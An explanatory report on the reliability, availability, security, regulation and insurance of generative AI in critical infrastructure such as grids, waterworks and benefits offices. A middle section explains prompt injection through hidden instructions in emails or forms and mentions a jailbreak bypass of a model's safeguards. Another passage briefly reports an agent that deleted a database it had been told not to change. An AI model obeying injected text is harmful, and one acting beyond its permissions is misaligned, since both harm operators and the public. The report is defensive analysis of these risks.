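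The best argument for human approval in critical systems is that some errors do much more harm than others. A grid engineer who refuses a safe maintenance request usually delays the work by a week, but stopping a dangerous one may prevent a blackout. Suppose a missed danger does 20 times as much harm as a needless delay, and the model is wrong in 1% of cases. An engineer who catches half of the errors then prevents more harm than she causes, even if she refuses almost one safe request in ten. The argument is weaker in an emergency department, where delay can also injure people.

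People can also get information that the model was not given. An engineer can phone the repair crew, and a case handler can ask a claimant for a missing payslip.

### What a supervisor needs

A supervisor needs enough time to understand a fault and respond. Bainbridge thought a person could shut down a process manually if it could safely run for several minutes while they worked out what was happening. Faults that develop within seconds need an automatic response, such as the monitor on the water tank. CISA warns that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators are aware of them. Where AI rewrites control logic, CISA recommends adding points at which a person has to step in, triggered by safety thresholds or readings from other sensors.

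The supervisor also needs information that doesn't come from the model. CISA suggests training operators to check AI output against separate instruments or their own senses. An engineer reviewing an outage request could run her own study before opening the model's. This takes about as long as doing the job without AI, so it removes much of the reason for using the model. A grid company could run independent studies only on the requests that could do the most damage and on a random sample of the rest.

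Supervisors must be free to refuse in practice. If approval takes one click and refusal takes a written explanation to a manager, they will probably approve too many cases. A target for the number of cases per hour would have a similar effect.

Finally, supervisors need practice without the AI. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or training them on a simulator if that is impractical. A benefits office could have staff decide one claim in ten before seeing the model's recommendation. The staff would keep their skills, and the office could investigate cases where staff and the model disagreed to estimate the model's error rate.

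The experiments with physicians and radiologists suggest that such a supervisor would catch between about 20% and 60% of plausible errors that trigger no alarm. HSE's figure of nine in ten applies only to distinct alarms. The experiments tested advisory use, so they are only a rough guide to approved action, but a catch rate of half is a more realistic starting assumption than nine in ten.

The share of errors a supervisor catches makes a large difference to how reliable the model has to be. In the waterworks example, the model could make one error in 180,000 decisions if the supervisor caught nine out of ten dangerous doses. If the supervisor catches only half, the model can make one error in 900,000 decisions, which is only twice the rate allowed with no supervisor.

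Operators can measure how often their staff catch errors by planting known errors among real cases and blocking those cases from taking effect. A hundred planted errors would give an estimate accurate to within about ten percentage points. Bainbridge warned that adding artificial computer failures would make staff distrust the system, so operators should tell staff beforehand that some cases are tests and afterwards which ones were.

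## What happens when the model is attacked or becomes unavailable?

A low error rate doesn't help much when a model is attacked or becomes unavailable. If the model becomes unavailable, its work goes back to people or conventional software, and the harm depends on whether they can still do it. The harm from an attack depends mainly on what the model has permission to do.

If a model gets one answer in 10,000 wrong and its service is available 99.5% of the time, then of 10,000 requests sent at random times, about one gets a wrong answer and 50 get no answer. Someone summarising old reports can try again later, but for a control room that needs an answer within a minute, the service fails about once in 200 requests, however accurate the model is.

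### How much outage a percentage allows

A year has 8,760 hours, so a service with availability A is out of use for 8,760 × (1 − A) hours a year.

| Availability | Outage in a year | Outage in a 30-day month |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3.7 days | 7.2 hours |
| 99.5% | 1.8 days | 3.6 hours |
| 99.9% | 8.8 hours | 43 minutes |
| 99.99% | 53 minutes | 4.3 minutes |
| 99.999% | 5.3 minutes | 26 seconds |

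In 2025, the status pages of OpenAI and Anthropic mostly showed uptime between 99% and 99.9% for their main services. Uptime of 99.9% allows just under nine hours of downtime a year, and a single incident can exceed that. ChatGPT was partly unavailable for more than ten hours on 10 June 2025, and the Amazon outage that followed changes by the coding agent Kiro lasted 13 hours.

The yearly average also gives every hour equal weight. A grid operator might need its model most in the 50 stormiest hours of the year. If storms damage the data centre's power or network links, and all 8.8 hours of outage fall within those 50 hours, the service is still available 99.9% of the time over the year but only 82% of the time during those 50 hours.

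### Several services at once, and a circle

An AI tool rarely depends on the model alone. It may also need a network link, a login service, a document database and the cloud platform that runs the software. If the tool needs n services, each with availability A, and they fail independently, its own availability is

Aⁿ

If a system needs five services that fail independently and are each available 99.9% of the time, its availability is 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.995, or about 44 hours of outage a year. That is about five times the outage each supplier advertises, even though every supplier has kept its promise.

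*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, points out that AI needs data centres, power, water and telecoms, while those sectors are starting to rely on AI. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) warns that disruption in data centres could set off cascading failures in other critical systems.

The worst time to lose the model is during a restart. A utility might use a hosted model to plan the order in which it restores power after a blackout. The data centre may have its own generators, but the phone network connecting it to the utility may have only a few hours of battery. Once the batteries run out, the utility can't reach the model until power returns, but it needs the model to restore power. Grid operators already avoid a similar problem by keeping some power stations that can start without electricity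 from outside. Likewise, an AI system needed for a restart shouldn't depend on anything that is waiting to be restarted.

Many operators could also lose the same model at once. ARI's *The Invisible Backbone*, a policy paper from a US advocacy group, notes that only a handful of companies build the models other sectors depend on, so a weakness in one model can spread to all the software built on it. An outage spreads the same way. Neighbouring utilities often help each other in an emergency, but that is harder if they have all lost the same tool.

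### The June 2026 withdrawal

A government order, not a technical fault, caused the longest recent loss of a leading model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, the US government ordered the company to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its other most advanced model, by foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all customers to comply.

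Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that an order about foreigners became a worldwide shutdown because Anthropic can't reliably sort its users by nationality. The company withdrew both models for everyone within hours. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks the Commerce Department most likely used a letter that imposes a licence requirement immediately, without public consultation. He says this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

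The government and Anthropic disagreed about whether the danger justified stopping the service. The government was concerned about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, described the result as a working cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the bypass had exposed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Who was right hardly matters to customers, because they lost the service in either case.

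On 26 June, the government partly lifted its block, letting a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after a suspension of 19 days by the count in MarketScale's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*. A service with 99.9% availability would take 52 years to accumulate that much downtime.

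Customers seem to have coped fairly easily, mostly because of the timing. The consultancy Gartner noted that Fable 5 had been live for only three days, which limited the immediate effect on organisations. Few could have built anything important on it. *Who pulls the plug* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. The same order would have been much harder to cope with a year after release, once customers had retired their earlier systems.

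The news site The State of AI reported that running sessions failed with errors, while new requests went to a weaker model. Switching models is a sensible way to keep a chatbot running, but in a critical system it replaces, without the operator's knowledge, a component that the operator has tested and approved. An error message at least lets control room staff see that the model is unavailable, whereas an answer from a substitute looks normal and has none of the test evidence behind it. Operators should therefore specify the exact model version in their software and have the software stop if that version isn't available.

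Another such order could come, and customers could not predict the resulting outage from a status page. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, says the June action led to "de facto licensing" of the most powerful US models.

### Hostile instructions in ordinary documents

An attacker may prefer to keep the model running and change what it does. A conventional controller reads a tank's level as a number and can't mistake it for a command, but a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as text in the same input. Developers train models to follow the user and ignore commands that appear in documents, but the model distinguishes them by the same learned calculation it uses for everything else, so it sometimes follows a command in a document.

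Prompt injection exploits this weakness. An attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, such as an email, a web page or a note attached to a form, and the model follows them. The attacker doesn't need access to the operator's network, only a way to get text to the model. Critical systems take in a lot of text from outsiders, including maintenance requests from contractors, letters from claimants and manuals from suppliers.

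The consequences of an attack depend on the model's authority. If the model only advises or needs approval to act, a hidden instruction might make it leave a conflict out of its summary or plan, but an engineer would still have a chance to notice. If the model acts alone, whoever wrote the instruction can potentially use every permission the model has.

Ordinary reliability testing is a poor measure of the risk of attack, because an attacker chooses the input. Thirty thousand typical requests handled without an error are evidence that the error rate for such requests is below one in 10,000. But those trials may not include the one odd wording in a million that makes the model misbehave, and an attacker who finds that wording can use it every time.

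Tests by people trying to break the model are more relevant, but they have limits too. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic worked with the US and British governments and private testers, who spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. None found a method that bypassed them broadly. Anthropic still expected someone to find one eventually, and said it suspected no provider could currently make a model fully resistant. Those tests concerned jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get around the safeguards. In prompt injection the user may be an innocent employee, but both attacks work by giving the model text that it handles wrongly, so there is little reason to expect perfect resistance to prompt injection either.

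The runtime monitor on the water tank is much better protection because it blocks a command that would overfill the tank, whether the model made a mistake or followed an attacker's instructions. This works only if the attacker can't also reach the monitor or its sensor. For benefit claims and other work without a measurable limit, the operator has to rely on restricting what the model can do.

### The Binance theft

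In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, using one of the company's own AI tools in the theft. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it, according to The Korea Herald's *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft* (2026).

*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) summarises Binance's report on the theft. In June, an engineer on the team that runs the exchange's wallets downloaded a tampered software tool. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and changed his credentials, but the attackers had already learned who did what on his team. In September, they approached a second engineer with a fake job offer, and he opened a malicious "assignment" on his work computer. On 20 October, they used that computer to get into an internal AI tool, and through it compromised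 the computers of two wallet engineers. One of those computers held a token for deploying software. Nine days later, the attackers used the token to run a malicious script, and five wallets began sending out money within minutes.

Muncaster doesn't explain how the AI tool gave the attackers access to the other computers, or mention prompt injection. The attackers seem to have used the tool from the computer of an employee who already had access to it. The case is therefore an example of a hijacked AI tool, but not evidence that hidden text caused the theft.

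Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thinks the AI tool was the only new element in the Binance hack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he lists the other steps: a poisoned software tool, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and a deployment permission that was too broad. "None of it required a model," he said. Segal sells a product that detects suspicious activity in video calls, so he has some commercial interest in the subject, but Binance's timeline supports him on this point.

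That makes the theft weaker evidence about language models than some headlines suggest. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, writes that the attackers used the AI tool to take control of the wallets, but according to the more detailed timeline, they used stolen credentials. The attackers might have found another way to the same two computers without the tool, which would have been much less useful to them without the token. Internal assistants are natural targets because they need access to many systems to be helpful, and companies may guard them less carefully than the systems themselves. Binance has since rebuilt both the tool and its access controls.

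The first transfers took four minutes, too little time for most people to understand an alarm and respond. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) reports that the thieves were still moving money almost four hours after the first theft. An automatic hourly limit on transfers out of the wallets might have saved more than a faster reaction. By 3 November, Binance and its partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, Constantin reports. A water company couldn't make a similar recovery once customers had drunk contaminated water.

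### Remedies and what they cost

A plant that runs the model on site, as Diablo Canyon does with its document search, can keep working through an internet failure or a provider's outage, and no provider can withdraw the model overnight. It can also keep using the version it has tested. But the plant becomes responsible for keeping the model available. If its only server breaks once a year and the spare part takes three days to arrive, availability is 99.2%, no better than a typical cloud service. A second server fixes that but roughly doubles the hardware cost. The plant also needs people who can maintain the system, and it may have to accept a weaker model, since companies don't usually let customers download their best ones. Running the model on site also doesn't protect it from hostile text in the documents.

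A data diode is a one-way device that sends information out of the control network and has no physical path back. A model in the office can then analyse pump readings, but neither the model nor anyone who hijacks it can send commands to the pumps through that link. This is the strongest of the remedies because it doesn't depend on software working correctly. However, the model can only advise. It can't act on the plant even with approval, so an engineer has to carry any recommendation in by hand. The model can also still affect the plant indirectly, since an engineer may load control code that it wrote.

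An assistant that looks up procedures needs permission only to read them. An agent that repairs routers may need to change one router at a time, as in the network Malik describes, where software blocks larger changes. These limits have to be set outside the model. The agent that deleted Lemkin's database had been told not to change anything, but its permissions allowed any change. Narrow permissions require little equipment but a lot of staff attention. Staff have to work out what each tool needs, and will be tempted to grant more whenever a missing permission holds up their work. Narrow permissions also make agents less useful, since much of an agent's appeal is that it can deal with whatever comes up.

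A second supplier provides less protection if both suppliers can fail from the same cause. Two services that are each available 99.5% of the time, and fail independently, are both out for only about 13 minutes a year. If a tenth of each one's outage has a shared cause, that rises to about 4.6 hours. This kind of shared failure happened on 18 November 2025, when a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT and Claude at the same time. When one large provider fails, its customers may also overload the others.

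Governments can also restrict access to several suppliers' models at once. On the day Mythos 5 became available again to trusted partners, OpenAI confirmed that under government pressure it would release GPT-5.6 only to a limited group at first, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Existing OpenAI customers lost nothing, but a buyer outside the United States with two American suppliers is less protected than it appears to be. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) summed up the message to such buyers as "Don't build your future on U.S. AI."

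The main drawback of a second supplier is the extra testing. An operator that has checked 30,000 answers from one model has to check another 30,000 from its replacement, and test again whenever either model changes. Keeping the previous version from the same supplier takes less work because the operator has already tested it, and this would have worked in June 2026.

Even with the other remedies in place, the system needs a practised way to work without any model. In a control loop, the conventional controller can keep the model's last target, but only for a while. A chlorine dose that was right on a dry evening may be wrong after a night of heavy rain. The controller therefore needs its own rule for choosing a safe target, and engineers have to decide in advance when that rule should take over.

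Where people are the fallback, its success depends on how many of them are left. CAISO's analysts spend about 40 hours in total on each day's outage requests. If a grid company with the same workload used a model to cut that to 10 hours and reduced its staff to match, a 19-day shutdown of the model would leave it 570 hours behind, or about two weeks of work for the original staff. The company could review only the most dangerous requests and postpone the rest, but equipment that misses maintenance becomes more likely to fail.

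Working without the model for one day a month would take 12 × 30 = 360 extra hours a year, about 3% of the 10,950 hours the company saves. That seems a modest amount of time to check that the fallback works, and the practice would also slow the loss of skill. Keeping enough trained people available, perhaps in other jobs, to cover a shutdown of several weeks would take more of the savings, so a company that counts all the saved hours as profit is in effect choosing to have no fallback.

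### Is it cheaper to build resilience early?

Pendleton and colleagues argue that operators are adopting AI faster than they are learning to guard against its risks. They compare this with utilities, which began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They expect AI to gradually replace workers, which would increase dependence on it and leave fewer chances to step in or reverse course. They want operators and governments to act now, before remedies become "too costly or impractical", and think the money flowing into AI is enough to cover the extra cost.

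The paper describes AI as becoming essential to managing the energy grid. For generative AI, this overstates present dependence, because grid companies use language models mostly for advice and could do without them tomorrow.

That objection strengthens the case for acting early, though. An operator whose model only advises still has the staff, procedures and conventional software that a fallback needs, so it only has to keep them. Once they are gone, it has to recruit and train people for a job that the model does on most days. Equipment also changes slowly, so a plant that installs a two-way link to an AI service in 2027 may still have it in 2040.

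A utility could reasonably wait on some measures. Models change every few months, so heavy spending on hardware for today's models, or on defences against today's attacks, may be wasted. Narrow permissions, one-way links and regular days of operating without the model carry little of that risk, because they work the same way whichever model the operator uses.

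## What do regulators, standards bodies and insurers allow?

Few laws forbid generative AI in critical systems. Most official guidance allows a language model to advise people, but not to make safety decisions or run dangerous equipment by itself. That guidance is largely voluntary, and the EU AI Act's binding rules for infrastructure and benefit decisions don't apply until December 2027. Some insurers have started to exclude generative AI from ordinary liability policies.

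### What nine agencies advise

In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and eight partner agencies concluded that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. Their main reason is that they doubt AI is dependable enough to make critical industrial decisions on its own, and a hallucination gives operators false information to act on. The agencies also warn that when automatic actions are tightly linked, one failure can set off others. Recovery could then be slow, because engineers often can't tell why a model produced a particular output.

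This reasoning also applies to advice, since an operator who believes a hallucination may take the wrong action. But the agencies' conclusion covers only decisions, and they don't define "safety decision". At CAISO, the reviewers decide, so Genie seems to be permitted as long as the reviewers also read the requests it doesn't flag.

The agencies attach conditions to other uses. An operator should first check whether an established technology would do the job. In their example, a company that wants to predict generator failures 30 days ahead sets targets in advance, including 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and requires that false alarms be rare. Operators should test an AI system away from live equipment first. Once it is running, they should send data out to it without giving it a standing connection into the control network. They should also limit active control without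 a human in the loop, and return to conventional automation or manual operation if the AI's output falls below a set standard.

In its advice on contracts, CISA says vendors should disclose the AI features in their products and let the operator switch them off. Vendors should also tell customers about any sign that the AI can give improper advice, so that a fault found at one plant becomes known at the others.

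None of this guidance is binding. The agencies "encourage" operators to follow it, and a water company doesn't break the law just by ignoring it. Other rules can still bind operators: companies that run the North American high-voltage grid, for example, must meet reliability standards whatever software they use. The guidance could also matter after an accident, when a court asks what a careful operator would have done.

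The agencies also give no failure rate at which a language model would become acceptable, so a vendor with a much better model has no threshold to meet.

### Functional-safety standards

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the main functional-safety standard, has very little about AI. It rates software techniques for each safety integrity level (SIL), including "artificial intelligence – fault correction", in which software uses AI to work out how to recover from a fault. The standard makes no recommendation for or against this technique at SIL 1 and rates it "not recommended" at SIL 2 to 4. Even at those higher levels, a developer can still try to justify the technique to an assessor.

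The rest of the standard is a bigger obstacle because it requires developers to trace each safety requirement through the design and code to a test. Nobody can do that for a language model, since no identifiable part of it corresponds to a requirement such as "close the valve above 8 bar".

In January 2024, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI. It sorts AI technology into three classes but contains no requirements that a product could pass or fail. Engineers can assess Class I with existing safety standards and Class II with additional methods, but they have no adequate methods for Class III. A large language model probably belongs in Class III for most safety functions, given how little anyone can prove about one.

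TR 5469 also sorts uses of AI into usage levels by how closely they are involved in a safety function. The table applies these levels to the waterworks in the earlier examples.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Makes decisions within the safety function | A model decides when to trigger the chlorine cutoff |
| A2 | Belongs to the safety system but doesn't make its decisions | A model looks for faults in the cutoff's sensor |
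| B1 and B2 | Helps engineers develop the safety system | A model writes or tests the cutoff's program |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A model sets the chlorine dose |
| D | Is outside the safety function and can't affect it | A model answers questions from a separate copy of the records |

Level C looks the most promising for language models that do more than advise. If a conventional cutoff protects customers, the model that sets the dose isn't part of the safety function, but its errors determine how often the cutoff has to act. Engineers already know how to account for how often a cutoff is needed, but they must be able to estimate how often the model makes dangerous errors.

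ISO and IEC have been working on a successor that would set requirements, TS 22440, which was still a draft in 2025. That December, CISA noted that international AI standards were mostly aimed at IT, and that AI systems may not meet the rigorous safety standards of OT. Without agreed requirements, a vendor who wants to certify a language model for a safety function has to persuade an assessor case by case.

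### A bright line for industrial control

*AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) proposes that regulators adopt a simpler rule, a "bright line" beyond which generative AI may not act alone. The briefing comes from a working group that the International Society of Automation (ISA) helped to set up, but it isn't an official ISA position. Participants came from equipment suppliers such as ABB, Honeywell and Schneider Electric, and from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid. The table summarizes the proposal.

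| Criticality of the controlled system | Examples | Generative AI | Machine learning of other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | Safety-related nuclear systems; grid systems whose misuse could cause cascading outages | Guides an operator, who decides | May act alone |
| Middle | Other nuclear systems important to safety; medium-impact grid systems | Suggests actions, and an operator chooses | May act alone |
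| Lowest | The rest of a nuclear plant; low-impact grid systems | May take limited actions alone | May act alone |

The suppliers use the term "command broker" for the person who makes the decision. Generative AI can't act alone in either of the top two rows, so the limit on autonomy is one row lower than the suppliers' bright line, which they draw between those two rows. They also want regulators to restrict AI that affects the work of a reliability coordinator. CAISO is a reliability coordinator, so Genie would be in the top tier, where it could stay in use as long as reviewers make the decisions.

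The suppliers treat the two kinds of AI differently because machine learning can be deterministic, while generative AI may respond differently to the same input. This is a weak basis for the rule, because engineers can make a language model repeatable, as the Thinking Machines experiment showed, and a repeatable model can still be wrong every time. In the briefing's own fictional accident, the error comes from a non-generative forecasting model. An operator relies on the forecast and raises a charging station's load limit too far, and the overload cuts off a local power line.

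A better reason is that engineers can test a small predictive model much more thoroughly, because it has a fixed set of inputs. The briefing's history of nuclear software supports a rule based on testing. In the early 2010s, US plants replaced safety-related circuit boards with software well over 20,000 lines long, the length some engineers consider the limit for formal proof. Plant owners offered performance tests instead of a proof, and the nuclear regulator approved the upgrades. For some extremely high-impact systems, engineers also put a simple device around the complex one and tested the simple device fully. The simple device is much like the runtime monitor on the water tank.

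On that precedent, a regulator could let a language model act alone within limits that a fully tested monitor enforces. The bright line would rule this out in the top two tiers, however good the monitor was. Still, one advantage of a rule fixed in advance over case-by-case judgement is that it would stop operators from gradually handing control to AI. The briefing describes hypothetical grid operators who find AI tools so useful that they eventually let the tools control the breakers.

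The suppliers have a commercial interest in rules that don't restrict their machine-learning products. Their proposal would also have limited reach, because regulations typically bind operators, not suppliers. Most of the 16 sectors the US government counts as critical have no regulator with enforceable rules of this kind.

### What the EU AI Act requires

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which took effect on 27 July 2026, changed the EU AI Act's definition of a safety component, which determines whether most AI in infrastructure counts as high-risk. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger people or property. A system intended solely to assist users, optimise performance or automate a task doesn't have a safety function.

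The provider determines a system's intended purpose, so it might try to escape the rules by calling a pump controller an energy-saving tool. The second half of the definition should prevent this, because a controller whose failure could flood a street is a safety component however the provider describes it. White & Case's law-firm summary, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, gives a similar interpretation of the change. A European version of Genie would be harder to classify. Its purpose is to assist users, but a conflict it missed could contribute to a blackout, and lawyers could argue over whether the human reviewers remove that danger.

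Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation and build in automatic logs. They must design the system so that people can oversee and stop it. Its accuracy must be "appropriate", and the provider must state it in the instructions. The Act sets no numerical threshold, so it has no equivalent of the SIL bands. Breaking these rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

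Extra duties apply when AI is used in decisions about people. A public agency has to assess the effect on fundamental rights before it uses a high-risk system, and a person seriously affected by a decision can ask what part the AI played. These duties don't apply to safety components in infrastructure. They help people challenge a wrong decision, but only if those people suspect it is wrong.

Providers of AI systems for benefit decisions, credit scoring and infrastructure assess their own compliance. The amended Act lists the kinds of system that outside assessors can apply to check. Biometric systems are the only high-risk use from *Annex III* on that list, and the other entries cover regulated products such as medical devices. The list has separate codes for generative AI and for agents in regulated products, so lawmakers evidently expect companies to seek approval for products that use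 them.

The 2026 amendment also postponed the main duties, which had been due to start on 2 August 2026.

| System | When the high-risk rules apply |
|---|---|
| New systems for infrastructure safety, benefits, credit or emergency triage | 2 December 2027 |
| New AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | Equivalent rules, under machinery law, by 2 August 2028 |
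| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |
| Other older systems | Only after a significant change in design |

One reason for the delay is that the technical standards aren't ready. A company that follows an official "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on how AI providers manage quality. The rest are still in development, so companies don't yet have an official method for showing that a model is accurate enough.

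Under the rule in the last row of the table, a vendor that sells a grid tool before December 2027 can go on selling the same type of tool afterwards without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Replacing the underlying language model could well count as a significant change, which would give the vendor a reason to keep an old model with known errors instead of switching to a better one. Any test evidence the vendor had collected would at least still apply to the old model.

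### Can regulators approve a model that generates text or keeps changing?

Aviation regulators have started with models that stay fixed. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that developers train and freeze before approval. These models may assist people or work in a team with them. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change.

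That distinction wouldn't rule out a frozen language model, but the model would have to meet the failure limit for its function. It should easily meet the limit for suggesting the wording of a cabin announcement. If an error could destroy the aircraft, no test could show that the model meets the one-in-a-billion limit. The EU's aviation regulators will also have to consider the AI Act's requirements when they write new rules, though most of the Act doesn't apply to aircraft directly.

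Nuclear regulation depends mainly on what a piece of equipment does in the plant. A search tool like Neutron doesn't control any equipment, so a US plant can generally install one without changing its operating licence. A model that controlled safety-related equipment would have to go through the full licensing process. In a joint 2024 paper, the US, British and Canadian nuclear regulators sorted uses of AI by how autonomous the AI is and how serious a failure would be, which makes the regulatory route much harder for an autonomous reactor controller than for a document assistant.

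The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has gone furthest in allowing updates. Since a 2022 change in the law, the maker of a medical device can submit a plan that sets out future changes to the software and the tests each new version must pass. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can release those updates without another review. This suits a model that the maker retrains on more scans, but it suits a chatbot built on another company's model less well, because the maker can't describe in advance what the next version of that model will change.

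As of October 2023, the FDA had authorised no device that used generative AI. US law doesn't require authorisation for certain software that gives recommendations to clinicians, provided they can review the basis for each recommendation themselves. The exemption therefore relies on clinicians checking the advice.

| Regulator | Can the model change after approval? | Easiest role for a generative model |
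|---|---|---|
| EASA and FAA | Their first guidance focuses on frozen models | Tasks with little effect on flight safety |
| US nuclear regulator | The plant has to assess changes to its licensed equipment | Searching and summarising documents |
| FDA | Yes, within a plan approved in advance | Advice that a clinician can check |
| EU, under the AI Act | Yes, if the first assessment covered the changes | Uses outside the high-risk list |

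The FDA's approach seems the best for other industries to copy. A grid regulator could approve a fixed set of tests, including replayed outage requests, and let the operator install any version of a model that passes. This would allow improvements without assuming that the next version is as good as the last, although vendors might eventually tune their models to the tests.

### New York asks utilities what they use

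New York's Public Service Commission voted on 17 September 2026 to make utilities report on their AI twice a year. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) describes the order as one of the first of its kind in the United States. Utilities must explain how they use AI and state whether each model is generative or classical machine learning. The first reports were due within 60 days, by about mid-November.

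New York's order covers gas, water and electric utilities (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). Current uses of AI include inspections, outage modelling and customer service (King, 2026, *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*). The commission's concerns include privacy and fabricated output. National Grid, one of the utilities, said it would provide the inventory.

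The order doesn't restrict the use of AI, and The News International mentions no duty to report errors. The reports could still fill a large gap in the data, because surveys such as ScottMadden's don't count generative tools separately. If utilities also stated whether each model advises, acts with approval or acts alone, comparing two reports six months apart would show whether utilities were giving AI more authority.

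### Who pays when the model is wrong?

In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 after the chatbot on its website gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website. The ruling fits the ordinary rule that an organisation is responsible for the tools it uses, although one small case doesn't set a precedent for power grids.

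Recovering the money from the vendor is harder, partly because software contracts often cap the vendor's liability at about a year's fees. If a utility pays $200,000 a year for an assistant that causes a $50 million loss, the cap would leave the utility with 99.6% of the loss. If an engineer approved the assistant's action, the vendor can also argue that the engineer should have caught the mistake. Customers may recover little from the utility, since many American utilities limit their liability for service interruptions unless they were grossly negligent.

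The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make European law more favourable to people injured by faulty products. It covers products sold after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. Injured people don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A court can presume a defect if the technology is so complex that proving one would be excessively difficult.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss. It could help a patient who received the wrong dose, but not someone who wrongly lost unemployment benefit. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI. The person who lost the benefit would have to appeal against the agency or bring a claim under national law.

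### Insurers want to know what they are covering

Ordinary liability policies previously did not mention AI, so an insurer might have to pay for harm from a language model as it would for harm from any other tool. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude harm arising from generative AI. The US insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion, which applies to almost any use of AI, for some management and professional liability policies.

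The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions. AIG said it had no plans to use them at the time. Even if regulators allow an exclusion, a particular operator's policy may not include it, so each operator would need to check its own.

Insurers' main fear is that one fault will hit many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 waterworks, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. If the accidents are unrelated, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, and a $20 million reserve would be enough in more than 99 years out of 100. Now suppose all the waterworks use the same model, and there is a 1% chance each year that a bad update causes the same accident at every site. The average cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer may pay nothing for decades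 and then owe $1 billion at once.

Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured AI performance since 2018. In 2025 the startup Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London launched a policy that can pay when a model performs much worse than it did at the start. If a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, for example, the policy might pay for the resulting losses. It wouldn't pay for a mistake alone if the chatbot had always been 85% accurate.

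Insurance like this gives operators a reason to measure the error rate, because neither they nor the insurer can price the policy or settle a claim without it. But it mainly protects against the model getting worse. If the waterworks' model kept making one dangerous error every five and a half years, the rate found in testing, the insurer might never have to pay.

The exclusions could cause disputes about the indirect route, in which a model writes code for a conventional controller. If a pump fails in 2035 because of code that a chatbot wrote in 2026, the insurer might argue that the damage arose from generative AI, even though no model was running at the time. To contest this, the operator would need records of which code came from a model and who reviewed it.

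### Are the rules too strict or too weak?

Critics who say the rules are too strict are mostly talking about the EU. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. She considers the 2026 changes mostly cosmetic and thinks they only give the EU more time. White & Case is more positive about the changes, but agrees that the deadline extension doesn't materially reduce the compliance work.

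Such costs can reduce safety as well as profits if they delay a model that makes fewer errors than people do. Regulatory uncertainty can also discourage companies as much as strict rules do. The suppliers that made the bright-line proposal report that companies hesitate to invest because they lack regulatory guidance, so some of them would apparently prefer a firm rule to none.

People who think the rules are too weak can point to several gaps. The nine agencies' advice is voluntary. The EU exempts many older systems, lets most providers of infrastructure and benefits systems assess themselves, and asks for "appropriate" accuracy without setting a number. American rules cover some sectors thoroughly and others hardly at all. Calling a tool advisory can exempt it from several sets of rules, even though people often follow wrong advice from such tools.

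The first complaint is partly justified for physical equipment with independent protection. A ban on autonomous action would add little safety where a properly tested monitor already prevents the harm, as it does on the water tank. Regulators could ask for evidence about the monitor and worry much less about the model.

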